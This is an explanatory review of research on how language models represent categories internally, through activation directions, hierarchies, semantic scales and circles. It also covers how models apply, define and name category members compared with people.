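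To see whether the vectors affect what a model writes, Lepori and colleagues added them to the activations of two small models as the models completed 30 unfinished sentences. Gemma-2-2B's usual suggestion for fixing a car was "a hammer and a screwdriver". With the vector for impossible events, its suggestions included a broken mirror, and with the one for inconceivable events, a smile. Other completions were odd, such as "team", or contained fragments of web-page code. The researchers measured success by how unlikely the completions were according to the original models, and this increased from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. That is the right order, but it is weak evidence, because an intervention that simply did more damage would also produce more unlikely text. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

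### Words a model is ready to say

To find the direction for "bird" in a given layer, Gurnee and colleagues worked out which small changes to an activation would make the model more likely to output the word "bird", either immediately or later in the text. This method needs no examples of birds, because the model's vocabulary already contains the word.

The calculation begins with how a small change to an activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, affects the final activation at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The effects form a table of derivatives, known as a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over many positions in a thousand prompts:

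$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The direction for "bird" at layer $\ell$ is $u_{\text{bird}}J_\ell$, where $u_{\text{bird}}$ is the unembedding vector. Suppose $u_{\text{bird}}$ is (1, 0), but the layers after $\ell$ typically swap the two numbers in an activation. The bird direction at layer $\ell$ is then (0, 1). An older method, the logit lens, uses the unembedding vector at every layer without this correction and works less well in earlier layers. Averaging over many prompts also matters, because the model might use the concept in an unusual way in any one prompt.

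A method that Gurnee and colleagues call the Jacobian lens scores every token in the vocabulary at each layer. The highest-scoring tokens are often words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" scored highly in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues then measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two amounts, which changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

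In 50 prompts that depended on an unstated step like this, swapping the step for another of the same kind produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the animals worked only in earlier layers than swapping the numbers, typically about 17% of the model's depth earlier. This suggests that the model represented the spider first and used it to work out the number of legs, rather than that the spider direction simply contained some of the direction for "8".

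A model should also be able to use a concept for more than one purpose. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the activations, the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked about France. But in a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, the replacement worked in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when the change was twice as strong. Most failures involved concepts that had scored weakly before the replacement. Number words did worst, either because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because the lens finds the wrong directions for them.

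Gurnee and colleagues tested which parts of a difference vector affect a model's answers. For 90 prompts with an unstated step, they averaged the activations from prompts that implied a concept, such as China, and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split each resulting vector into a part made from up to 25 Jacobian lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the vector's variance, but exchanging it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Exchanging the remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in 6% when they prevented the change from affecting the lens directions later on. So a difference vector can detect a concept reliably even though most of it has little to do with how the model uses the concept to reach an answer.

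When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of animals beginning with "shark", the top tokens after the first word included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, most of the top tokens were animals, including some it hadn't read. When the list switched to colours, a single colour was enough to replace most of the animals. With unrelated words, only about six of the words already read were present at any point. The model seems to represent the shared category partly by making many of its members available at once. This resembles an exemplar model in some ways, but an exemplar model compares a new item with remembered ones, and this experiment doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 does this.

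The paper's title refers to the global workspace, a theory in neuroscience about how information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lens directions have a similar role. When they removed the ten strongest directions at each position across many layers, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text but failed almost all problems with an unstated step. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, comment on the comparison with the brain. Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop the theory, and Gurnee and colleagues changed their paper partly in response to the pair's questions, so the commentary is closer to a review than an independent replication. The online explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but most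 of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

The lens is also limited because it has directions only for single tokens. "Bird" is likely to be one token, but a rare name such as "dunnock" may consist of several, and some concepts have no name. Gurnee and colleagues suggest ways of extending the method to longer phrases. Even then, it would produce a list of words without the relations between them. If "robin", "bird" and "worm" all score highly, the list doesn't show that the robin is the bird and the worm is its food.

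## How categories are arranged inside language models

Researchers have looked for relations between concepts, such as a robin being a kind of bird, in the angles and distances between the concepts' vectors.

### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis says that many concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space, which can mean several things. For the concept "female", subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" should give roughly the same direction as subtracting "man" from "woman". How far an activation extends in that direction should show whether the concept is present. Adding the direction to an activation should make the model more likely to write "queen" than "king". The same direction may not work for all of these, since in AxBench linear probes detected concepts well but were poor at steering the model's output.

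*The Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2023), by Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch, connected these meanings mathematically for a model's final layer. Its method needs pairs of contrasting words, so it doesn't cover categories like "bird", which has no opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), by Park, Choe and colleagues, extended the method to such categories and to the relations between broader and narrower ones.

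They first had to decide how to measure angles. A model's predictions depend only on dot products between final activations and unembedding vectors. If you doubled the first number in every unembedding vector and halved the first number in every final activation, no probability would change. But the unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, would become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which aren't. So the model's behaviour doesn't determine which vectors are at right angles.

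Park and colleagues chose a scaling that should put two concepts at right angles if they can vary independently. Language and sex are an example, because you can change "king" to the French "roi" or to "queen" without making the other change. They estimated this scaling with a standard operation called whitening:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1/2}\,(u_y - \bar u).$$

Here $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of token $y$, $\bar u$ is the average of these vectors over the vocabulary, and $\mathrm{Cov}(u)$ measures how their coordinates vary together. After whitening, the vectors are centred on zero and spread equally in every direction. Rescaling the activations in the opposite way keeps the model's probabilities the same.

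### A vector for "animal"

Adding an "animal" vector to an activation should make animal words more likely. It shouldn't favour some animals over others, because then it would partly represent those animals. This requirement determines a lot about the vector. If $\ell$ is the rescaled activation, the model's preference for "cat" over "dog" is

$$\log\frac{p(\text{cat})}{p(\text{dog})} = \ell \cdot \big(g(\text{cat}) - g(\text{dog})\big).$$

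Adding a vector $v$ to $\ell$ changes this preference by $v \cdot (g(\text{cat}) - g(\text{dog}))$. For the change to be zero, "cat" and "dog" must have the same dot product with $v$, and so must all other animal words. The same argument gives all the remaining words a single lower value, which a suitable choice of origin turns into zero. Park and colleagues then set the length of the vector so that

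$$\frac{g(y)\cdot v_{\text{animal}}}{v_{\text{animal}}\cdot v_{\text{animal}}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal word} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This ideal is close to the classical view, since a penguin would be exactly as much a bird as a robin. Park and colleagues expect real words in a trained model to scatter around 1 and 0, but they didn't compare that scatter with typicality ratings.

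### From "animal" to "bird"

Changing "animal" to "bird" makes a representation more specific without making it any more or less an animal. Park and colleagues prove that, if such vectors exist, the step between them must be at right angles to the broader category:

$$v_{\text{animal}} \cdot (v_{\text{bird}} - v_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

If the two weren't at right angles, adding the animal vector would also change how likely the model was to choose a bird over other animals.

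Suppose "animal" is (3, 0, 0, 0), "bird" is (3, 2, 0, 0), "mammal" is (3, 0, 2, 0) and "fish" is (3, 0, 0, 2). The step from "animal" to "bird" is (0, 2, 0, 0), which is at right angles to "animal" because their dot product is zero. The step from "mammal" to "bird" is (0, 2, −2, 0), which is also at right angles to "animal". But "bird" and "mammal" aren't at right angles to each other, because both include the "animal" vector. The cosine of the angle between them is 9/13, or about 0.69, where 0 would mean a right angle and 1 would mean the same direction.

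In this example, "bird", "mammal" and "fish" are the corners of a triangle. If they lay along a line, no step along that line could make "fish" more likely without changing the balance between "bird" and "mammal". In a triangle, a step towards "fish" at right angles to the side joining the other two can leave their balance unchanged. Four categories need a triangular pyramid for the same reason. These shapes are called simplexes, and each has one more corner than it has dimensions. The proof assumes that the model can give the categories any combination of probabilities.

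### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma-2B, whose final activations have 2,048 numbers, and found largely similar results with Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category $w$, they calculated

$$v_w = (\tilde g_w \cdot \mathbb{E}[g_w])\,\tilde g_w, \qquad \tilde g_w = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w]}{\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w]\rVert},$$

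where $\mathbb{E}[g_w]$ is the average of the members' vectors. This average is already a kind of difference vector, because the whole vocabulary averages zero. The inverse of the covariance, which they had to approximate, reduces the weight of directions in which the members differ a lot.

The researchers estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. The held-out words scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0, as the theory predicts. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. Most WordNet categories therefore seem to have a direction that also applies to member words that weren't used to estimate it.

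Park and colleagues also calculated how adding the direction from one category to another would change the log odds between pairs of words. They compared this with the change for a narrower contrast, whose log odds should stay the same.

| Direction added | Change in the intended contrast | Narrower contrast | Change in the narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| From plant to animal | 5.13 | Mammal or reptile | −0.06 |
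| From fluid to solid | 9.83 | Crystal or food | 0.38 |
| From scientist to contestant | 14.42 | Athlete or player | −0.15 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. Individual pairs varied considerably even where the average change was near zero. The standard deviation for the mammal and reptile pairs was 1.22, so the odds for a particular pair could easily triple or fall to a third. The calculation also depends more on the fitting than an ordinary intervention does. It uses only the unembedding vectors, gives the same answer for every text, and tests the same words that the researchers used to estimate the directions.

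### Would any list of words do?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles and simplices appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. In its tests, Park and colleagues' code produced much the same geometry for emotion words as for five nonsense categories, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The geometry also appeared when Gemma's unembedding vectors were replaced with random ones.

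Near-right angles are expected in a space of 2,048 dimensions, because the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so almost all pairs are nearly perpendicular. Whitening pushes the vocabulary further towards this arrangement. Simplices are even less surprising, since any three points that aren't on a line form a triangle, which is a two-dimensional simplex.

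The objection's example is a vocabulary of six letters, in which "a", "b" and "c" are "bleggs" and "a" alone is a "lant". Suppose whitening has put the six letters' vectors at right angles to each other, each with length 1. The vector for "blegg" is then (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and the vector for "lant" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The dot product of "blegg" with the step from "blegg" to "lant" is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the two are at right angles even though the categories are meaningless.

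Park and colleagues' results with shuffled vectors confirm this. When they estimated the categories from complete word lists, the right angles remained after shuffling, because every word on the "bird" list was still on the "animal" list. They then drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so many birds were missing from the animal sample. The cosine fell to about −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed close to zero with the real ones.

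To see why, suppose each category's vector is the average of its members' vectors. The right angle then only means that birds score as highly on the animal vector as animals in general do. With real vectors, birds missing from the animal sample still score about as high as the animals in it. After shuffling, the missing birds have nothing in common with those animals, so birds as a group score too low. If the word vectors were all at right angles and birds made up a third of the animals, the cosine would be about −0.19, close to what Park and colleagues found.

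This is good evidence against the claim that the geometry has nothing to do with meaning. But it comes from real categories extending to words missing from the sample, which the earlier test had already shown. The right angles add little, especially since Nava and Wyart obtained similar ones from word co-occurrence alone.

Another of Park and colleagues' controls is less useful. They replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from zero. That would happen even if all category vectors were at right angles. For example, if the random parent is (1, 0) and the child is (0, 1), the step from parent to child is (−1, 1), and its cosine with the parent is about −0.71. The simplices are still weak evidence too, because nonsense categories form them just as easily.

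"Joy" and "sadness" are opposites, but not in every respect that matters for predicting words. A funeral speech, for example, may make both more likely than a recipe does. This weakens the objection that their directions should not be nearly at right angles. Still, anyone who wants to make a text sadder by subtracting joy would need a different direction.

### Names and earlier layers

Park and colleagues studied single tokens in the final layer only. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked at earlier layers and included names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". They used hierarchies of places, research topics, people, organizations and organisms, in four models from the Llama and Qwen families. They kept only facts that the model got right in a multiple-choice test.

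They assumed that a simple formula connects the activation for a member with a later activation for its category. If $s$ is the activation for "Osaka" and $o$ is the activation for "Japan", then

$$o \approx W s + b.$$

They calculated $W$ and $b$ from the model's own derivatives. Running the formula backwards from "Japan" gives a direction that places in Japan should share. Sakata and colleagues used a separate formula for each level of each hierarchy, and tested each one on branches they hadn't used to find it. For places, they found the formula using Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested it on Asia and Africa.

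The researchers assigned each name to the category whose direction had the largest dot product with the name's activation. They also tried to change the model's answer by subtracting the correct category's direction and adding another category's. This changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer for Hank Aaron from baseball player to soccer player, but it did not change the answer for LeBron James to tennis player.

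| Domain | Correct category, using the formula | Correct category, using the members' average | Answer changed as intended, using the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 41% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 29% | 35% |
| People | 89% | 47% | 65% |
| Organizations | 93% | 35% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 44% | 57% |

The results for branches not used to fit the formula are stronger evidence than Park and colleagues' results for new words. They suggest that the model relates Osaka to Japan in roughly the way it relates Lyon to France. The information occupied only about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have several thousand. Each domain's hierarchy occupied its own set of dimensions, but the hierarchies had a similar structure.

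Some of the method's mistakes look like ones people make. It correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans, but then put it with fish instead of mammals. Finding a category in the activations also didn't guarantee control over the model's answer. On examples that all four models knew, the method found the right category for 80% of organisms in Qwen3 14B, but changed the answer as intended only 12% of the time.

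### Beautiful, soft and good

Categories also differ in properties such as size and danger, which needn't form a hierarchy. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, measured properties like these on 32 scales, including beautiful to ugly and natural to artificial. They built each scale by averaging the differences in activation between ten pairs of opposites. They compared the positions of 360 words on these scales with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, the correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8.

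When people's ratings on two scales tended to rise together, the model's directions for those scales also tended to point the same way. The three dimensions that captured the most variation among the 32 directions accounted for more than 45% of it in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% if the directions had all been at right angles and equally long. Psychologists since the 1950s have found that people's ratings also mostly reduce to three dimensions, roughly how good, strong and active something seems.

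When Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed a word's activation along one scale, the model's judgments of that word on other scales also changed, especially on scales whose directions were closer to the one being steered. For example, pushing "piano" toward "beautiful" should also make the model more likely to call a piano "soft". Both the intended effects and these side effects were weaker in the larger model.

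The finding is compatible with the right angles Park and colleagues found. They whitened the final layer, which removes correlations across the vocabulary, whereas Kozlowski and Boutyline used ordinary activations from earlier layers. The comparison shows how much the apparent arrangement depends on how it is measured. The angles between ordinary activations seem more useful for predicting what an intervention in the middle of a model will do.

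### Movement and circles

A fixed vector for a category also leaves out the effect of context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, treat a concept as a cloud of points, one for each context in which the word appears. They recorded the activations for about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt, then in prompts about the word's category, appearance, typical situations, emotional associations or general facts. For each word $w$, they calculated the shift

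$$\phi(w,\tau) = r(w,\tau) - r(w,\tau_0),$$

where $r(w,\tau_0)$ is the activation in the neutral prompt and $r(w,\tau)$ is the activation in another prompt.

Asking about categories moved different words in different ways, so one vector could not describe the change. Across 23 models, the main direction of variation accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance in the shifts. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less, and words for concrete things moved in more similar directions than abstract words did. These correlations were modest, between about 0.2 and 0.4 in size, in the four models for which Hu and colleagues give detailed results. The pattern of shifts was partly the same across models.

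So a difference vector for "bird" is at best an average over the contexts the researcher used. That may be enough to sort robins from hammers, but it could fail where people's judgments depend on the setting, as when they judged water differently at a home pool than in a science test.

Some concepts need more than one direction even in a fixed context. Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), found that models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Two numbers can describe a day's position:

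$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right),$$

where $k$ runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. The first number alone can't identify every day, because it is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. The second is different for every day, but going forward a day sometimes raises it and sometimes lowers it. To go two days forward, the model can rotate the position by two sevenths of a turn, and the rotation takes Sunday to Tuesday without a special rule for the end of the week. When Engels and colleagues changed the position on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the models' answers to questions like "what day is two days after Monday?" changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the models use the circle.

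A circle could form without a mechanism for calendars, though. Nava and Wyart describe earlier work in which circles for months arose from word co-occurrence, because months in the same season appear in similar contexts. A model could also have both a circle and directions for categories, using one direction to tell days from other things and two more to tell Monday from Tuesday.

### Natural kinds, artifacts and social roles

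None of these arrangements clearly separates natural kinds from other categories. Park and colleagues' theory requires only that the words for one category be among the words for another, so it applies equally to "bird" and "animal" and to "chair" and "furniture". The results in their intervention table are similar for plants, fluids and scientists. Park and colleagues call some sets of categories "natural", but they mean that the model can vary the categories' probabilities freely.

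The hierarchies of people and organizations that Sakata and colleagues studied also had much the same structure as the hierarchy of organisms. The method classified organisms less accurately, but that doesn't show that the model represents them differently. The organism hierarchy has 87 categories at its second level, compared with 35 for people and 21 for organizations, so there were more incorrect categories to choose from.

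Kozlowski and Boutyline's scale from natural to artificial comes closest to a distinction between kinds. Where the models placed things on this scale correlated with people's ratings, so the activations contain some information about how natural a thing seems. But rating a category as natural is different from believing that its members share a hidden essence. "Shaman" could fall near "carpenter" on this scale even if the model represented only shamans as having an essence.

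## How language models apply categories

People can often apply a concept that they can't define. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in language models. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as "Shakespearean sonnet" and "sunk cost fallacy", and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. But the models often made mistakes when using concepts they had defined correctly. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme that fitted it, and then correctly answered that its words didn't rhyme.

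The researchers tested in three ways whether a model could use each concept. The model had to say whether an example fitted the concept, produce an example that met an extra condition, or edit an example so that it fitted or stopped fitting. For instance, it might have to supply the missing part of a haiku.

| Task | Wrong answers after a correct definition | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
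| Classifying examples | 28% | 24–33% |
| Producing examples | 40% | 23–62% |
| Editing examples | 40% | 29–52% |

An error rate of 28% on the classification questions is poor, since guessing would give 50%. Mancoridis and colleagues report it as 55% because they doubled the error rate for this task so that guessing would score 100%. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the doubling for making the results harder to read. It then halves the figures for all three tasks, although Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the classification figures.

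The name "potemkin" comes from the story of villages that were only painted fronts. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a correct definition shows understanding in a person because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and also write the wrong poems. To state this exactly, let $f(x)$ be 1 if someone counts $x$ as a correct use of the concept and 0 if not, and let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation $f$ that a person might have,

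$$f(x) = f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*.$$

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it answers every question in $S$ correctly but still interprets the concept wrongly. We would then learn little about the model's understanding from exams designed for people.

The LessWrong post objects that students memorise definitions to pass exams without being able to apply them, and that Mancoridis and colleagues give no scores for people on the same tasks. Its author still guesses that people would make fewer mistakes than the models did. Without scores for people, we can't tell how much of the gap between defining and applying a concept is peculiar to models. People are also less consistent than the theory of keystones suggests. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people and models make similar mistakes when changing one word in an everyday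 problem about cause and effect changes the right answer. Those problems don't involve defining a concept, so they can't show how people would score on Mancoridis and colleagues' tasks.

The contrast with human categories is also less direct than it looks. Like the classical view, the theory assumes that under a correct interpretation, every case either fits the concept or doesn't. That suits sonnets, which people usually learn about from a definition, but not furniture, since people change their minds about whether bookends count. Some of the 32 concepts may be more like furniture. For psychological biases, the models had to classify 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists supplied the correct answers. When a model disagreed with them, it may have misapplied the concept, or the post may have been a borderline case.

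### Contradicting one's own rule

A model that misapplies a concept such as slant rhyme may make the same mistake consistently, or it may apply the concept inconsistently. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues prompted models to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. On average, the model's classification conflicted with the original request about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model that generates reasoning before answering.

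But working through a problem didn't help on every test. In another test, models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had already got right, then graded the answers. The grades conflicted with the expected grades about 31% of the time on average and 33% of the time for o3-mini.

All these models are now old. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) ran a similar test on five 2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Normally the solver then applies the rule to one new grid, which the five models did correctly for 63–89% of the puzzles.

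Beger and colleagues also asked models to write a program that carries out the rule, pick out pairs that follow it, invent a new pair, correct a pair that breaks it, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one. The models managed all five tasks for only 21–58% of the puzzles, and for 1–8% of 50 new puzzles that the researchers made.

Passing five tests is harder than passing one, so Beger and colleagues looked for cases where a model contradicted a rule it had stated correctly. On the original puzzles, when a model's program was correct but one of its other answers was wrong, the program agreed with that answer only 21% of the time. They take this as direct evidence of potemkins. But a correct program will nearly always conflict with a wrong answer, so low agreement is almost guaranteed. A better measure would be how often models with a correct program give wrong answers.

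In a more informative experiment, they took 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and ran the tests again. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tests once, and in 20.2% when given the same test five times. Changing the test does expose some extra failures, but most would probably have appeared if the researchers had repeated one test. Much of the apparent gap between stating a rule and using it may therefore be ordinary unreliability.

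On the new puzzles, the models were also worse at stating the rule than at using it. They wrote a correct program for 6–25% of the puzzles but worked backwards correctly for 29–71%. This is closer to the human pattern of using a concept without being able to define it. The comparison favours working backwards, though, because a program had to work on many grids and a backwards answer on only one. A rule for recolouring squares is also much more precise than what people know about a category such as weeds.

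### Definitions under pressure

The high score for definitions partly reflects the choice of concepts. Textbooks contain standard definitions of a Shakespearean sonnet, so a model can reproduce one. Philosophers test a definition by looking for counterexamples, as Fodor did when he tried to define "to paint". *The Counterexample Game* (2026) has language models do the same and revise the definition after each proposed counterexample. The definitions grew from 11 words to an average of 95 without becoming more accurate. The longer ones tended to become lists of special cases.

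Invalid counterexamples may partly explain why the models failed to improve the definitions. Only 36% of counterexamples were valid when Anthropic's Claude Opus played both roles, and 21% when different models took part. A model that revises a definition in response to an invalid counterexample is correcting a flaw the definition doesn't have. The experiment therefore shows that these models are poor at improving definitions, but leaves open whether better definitions exist.

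Models can also overlook a missing condition. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models had to spot definitions that the researchers had falsified. All the models missed the same 69, and 62 of those had a structural fault, such as a missing condition. For example, the original definition of "conversational" requires the interaction between the user and the system to resemble a human dialogue. The models accepted a version that left out "between the user and the system", although that version would also cover two computers exchanging messages.

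Someone who used the definition as a checklist should notice that a condition was missing, although the missing words are easy to supply and people would probably overlook them too. The models seem to have compared the sentence with what they had already learned about the term. A model can therefore accept or repeat a definition without using its conditions to decide what the term covers.

### Name a tree

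People tend to name typical members of a category first, and language models show this tendency much more strongly. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model normally answered each request eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "carrot" 92% for vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of the answers.

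For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with lists that American undergraduates produced around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of them.

| | Models | People's first responses |
|---|---|---|
| "Oak" for a tree | 95% | 31% |
| "Orange" for a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| "Tomato" for a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |
| Share of the most common answer, average of 20 categories | 69% | 36% |

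Parikh warns that this is not a matched experiment. The students listed as many members as they could, and he took the first from each list, whereas the models gave a single word. Six of the comparisons also come from a separate run with 44 models, because the students had seen different wording. Wording matters a good deal, as the models gave "diamond" only 30% of the time when asked for "a gemstone" but 88% of the time when asked for "a precious stone".

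Each student contributed one answer per category, while each model contributed up to eight. The gap remained when Parikh gave each model a single vote, for its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The differences between the procedures are unlikely to explain the whole gap for "oak", so the models' answers probably are less varied.

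Country was one of the two exceptions. Two thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived, but the models named it only twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others. Unlike the students, the models have no home country to name first.

The models didn't simply choose the most common word. "Potato" appears in text more often than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of the 828 answers for vegetables. There were only 14 categories, out of 96, in which the models' preferred answer was also the most common in text of the words they gave.

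Parikh also tested the open model OLMo 3.1 32B at different stages of its training. The model gave the usual answer 23% of the time before it was trained to follow instructions and 54% of the time after the first stage of that training. Part of this rise came from learning to answer the question at all, so Parikh also compared the probabilities the model gave to each category's most popular answers. It ranked the usual answer first in 68% of categories both before and after that stage, but the probability of that answer rose from 0.44 to 0.58. The further training seems to have strengthened an existing preference.

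A model that prefers "oak" may still have a broad category of trees. If it ranks oak slightly above maple as an example and always gives its top-ranked example, it will say "oak" every time. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian" and 34% were "rambutan". The models could evidently name fruits other than apples, but they still tended to name the same ones. Researchers would have to ask a model to rate or classify maples to find out whether it treats maple as a poorer example of a tree.

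### Temperature and variety

How varied a model's answers are also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours its most probable tokens. At temperature $T$, the probability of token $w$ is

$$p_T(w) = \frac{e^{u_w \cdot h / T}}{\sum_v e^{u_v \cdot h / T}},$$

which is the usual formula when $T = 1$. Suppose a model gives "oak" a probability of 50%, "maple" 30% and "pine" 20% at that setting. At a temperature of 0.3, "oak" rises to about 81%. At a temperature of 2, it falls to about 42%. The order of the three never changes.

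Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, used word associations to test whether a higher temperature could make a model's answers look like those of a group of people. In the human data, about 100 people saw each cue word and gave the first words that came to mind. The researchers gave 490 of the same cues to three open models, 100 times each, at four temperatures. For "beach", the first answer was "sand" for 47% of people, 49% of Mistral 7B's runs, 31% of Llama 3.1 8B's and 100% of Qwen 2.5 32B's.

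Rodriguez and colleagues also measured what they call typicality. Here the word means how common an answer is among people, rather than how good an example it is of a category (sand isn't a kind of beach). If a share $S$ of people gave a particular response to a cue, its score is

$$\frac{S - \text{mean share}}{\text{standard deviation of the shares}},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the different responses people gave to that cue. A high average score means that a model mostly gives popular answers.

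| | Different first responses per cue | Average popularity score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B, temperature 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral 7B, temperature 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, temperature 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, temperature 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

No setting matched people on both measures. Raising the temperature made Mistral's answers nearly as varied as people's, but many of the extra answers were ones that few or no people gave. Qwen hardly changed and almost always gave the most popular answer. That might be because Qwen is larger, but the three models also come from different developers. All three are old and fairly small by current standards.

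When psychologists compare models with people, a hundred runs of one model are not equivalent to a sample of a hundred participants. The spread of the model's answers also depends partly on its temperature, a setting that someone chose. The census has the same difficulty, since 47 of its 105 models showed no visible effect when Parikh requested a temperature of zero.

### Extending a property

Category-based induction tests how a model uses its categories. People are more willing to believe that all birds have an unfamiliar property if they learn that robins have it than if they learn that penguins do. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) tested early models for this effect, using properties such as loving onions. In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023), Simon Han and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a wider range of these problems.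 Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, describe the results as broadly similar to people's.

This is hard to interpret with real animals, because a model may have read that robins and sparrows share the property in question, or it may have read about Han's human experiments. Sobotka and colleagues avoided this problem by making up eight things, with names like "bisder" and "ruper", and arranging them in a tree, with four pairs forming two groups of four. The members of each pair shared made-up properties, as did the members of each group of four. The researchers added sentences about these things to the ordinary text on which they were training models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo 2. The sentences never named a category, so a model could discover the groups only from the shared properties.

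One further property appeared with just one member of a pair. For example, the text might say "bisder chubbles bragely" but never say this of ruper, the other member. Other properties appeared with just one thing from outside the pair. If a model has learned the groups, it should give a higher probability to "ruper chubbles bragely" than to a sentence that gives ruper a property of something more distant. Sobotka and colleagues measured the difference as

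$$\log p(P \mid \text{ruper}) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i} \log p(C_i \mid \text{ruper}),$$

averaged over several sentence patterns. Here $P$ is the property of ruper's partner, and the $C_i$ are the properties of the more distant things. If $P$ has a probability of 0.02 and each $C_i$ has 0.005, the difference is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

The models extended properties more readily within a pair. This tendency disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the text, so those properties must have caused it. The tendency was stronger in models that had been trained on more ordinary text beforehand. In OLMo 2 1B, the activations for the eight names also formed exactly the correct tree.

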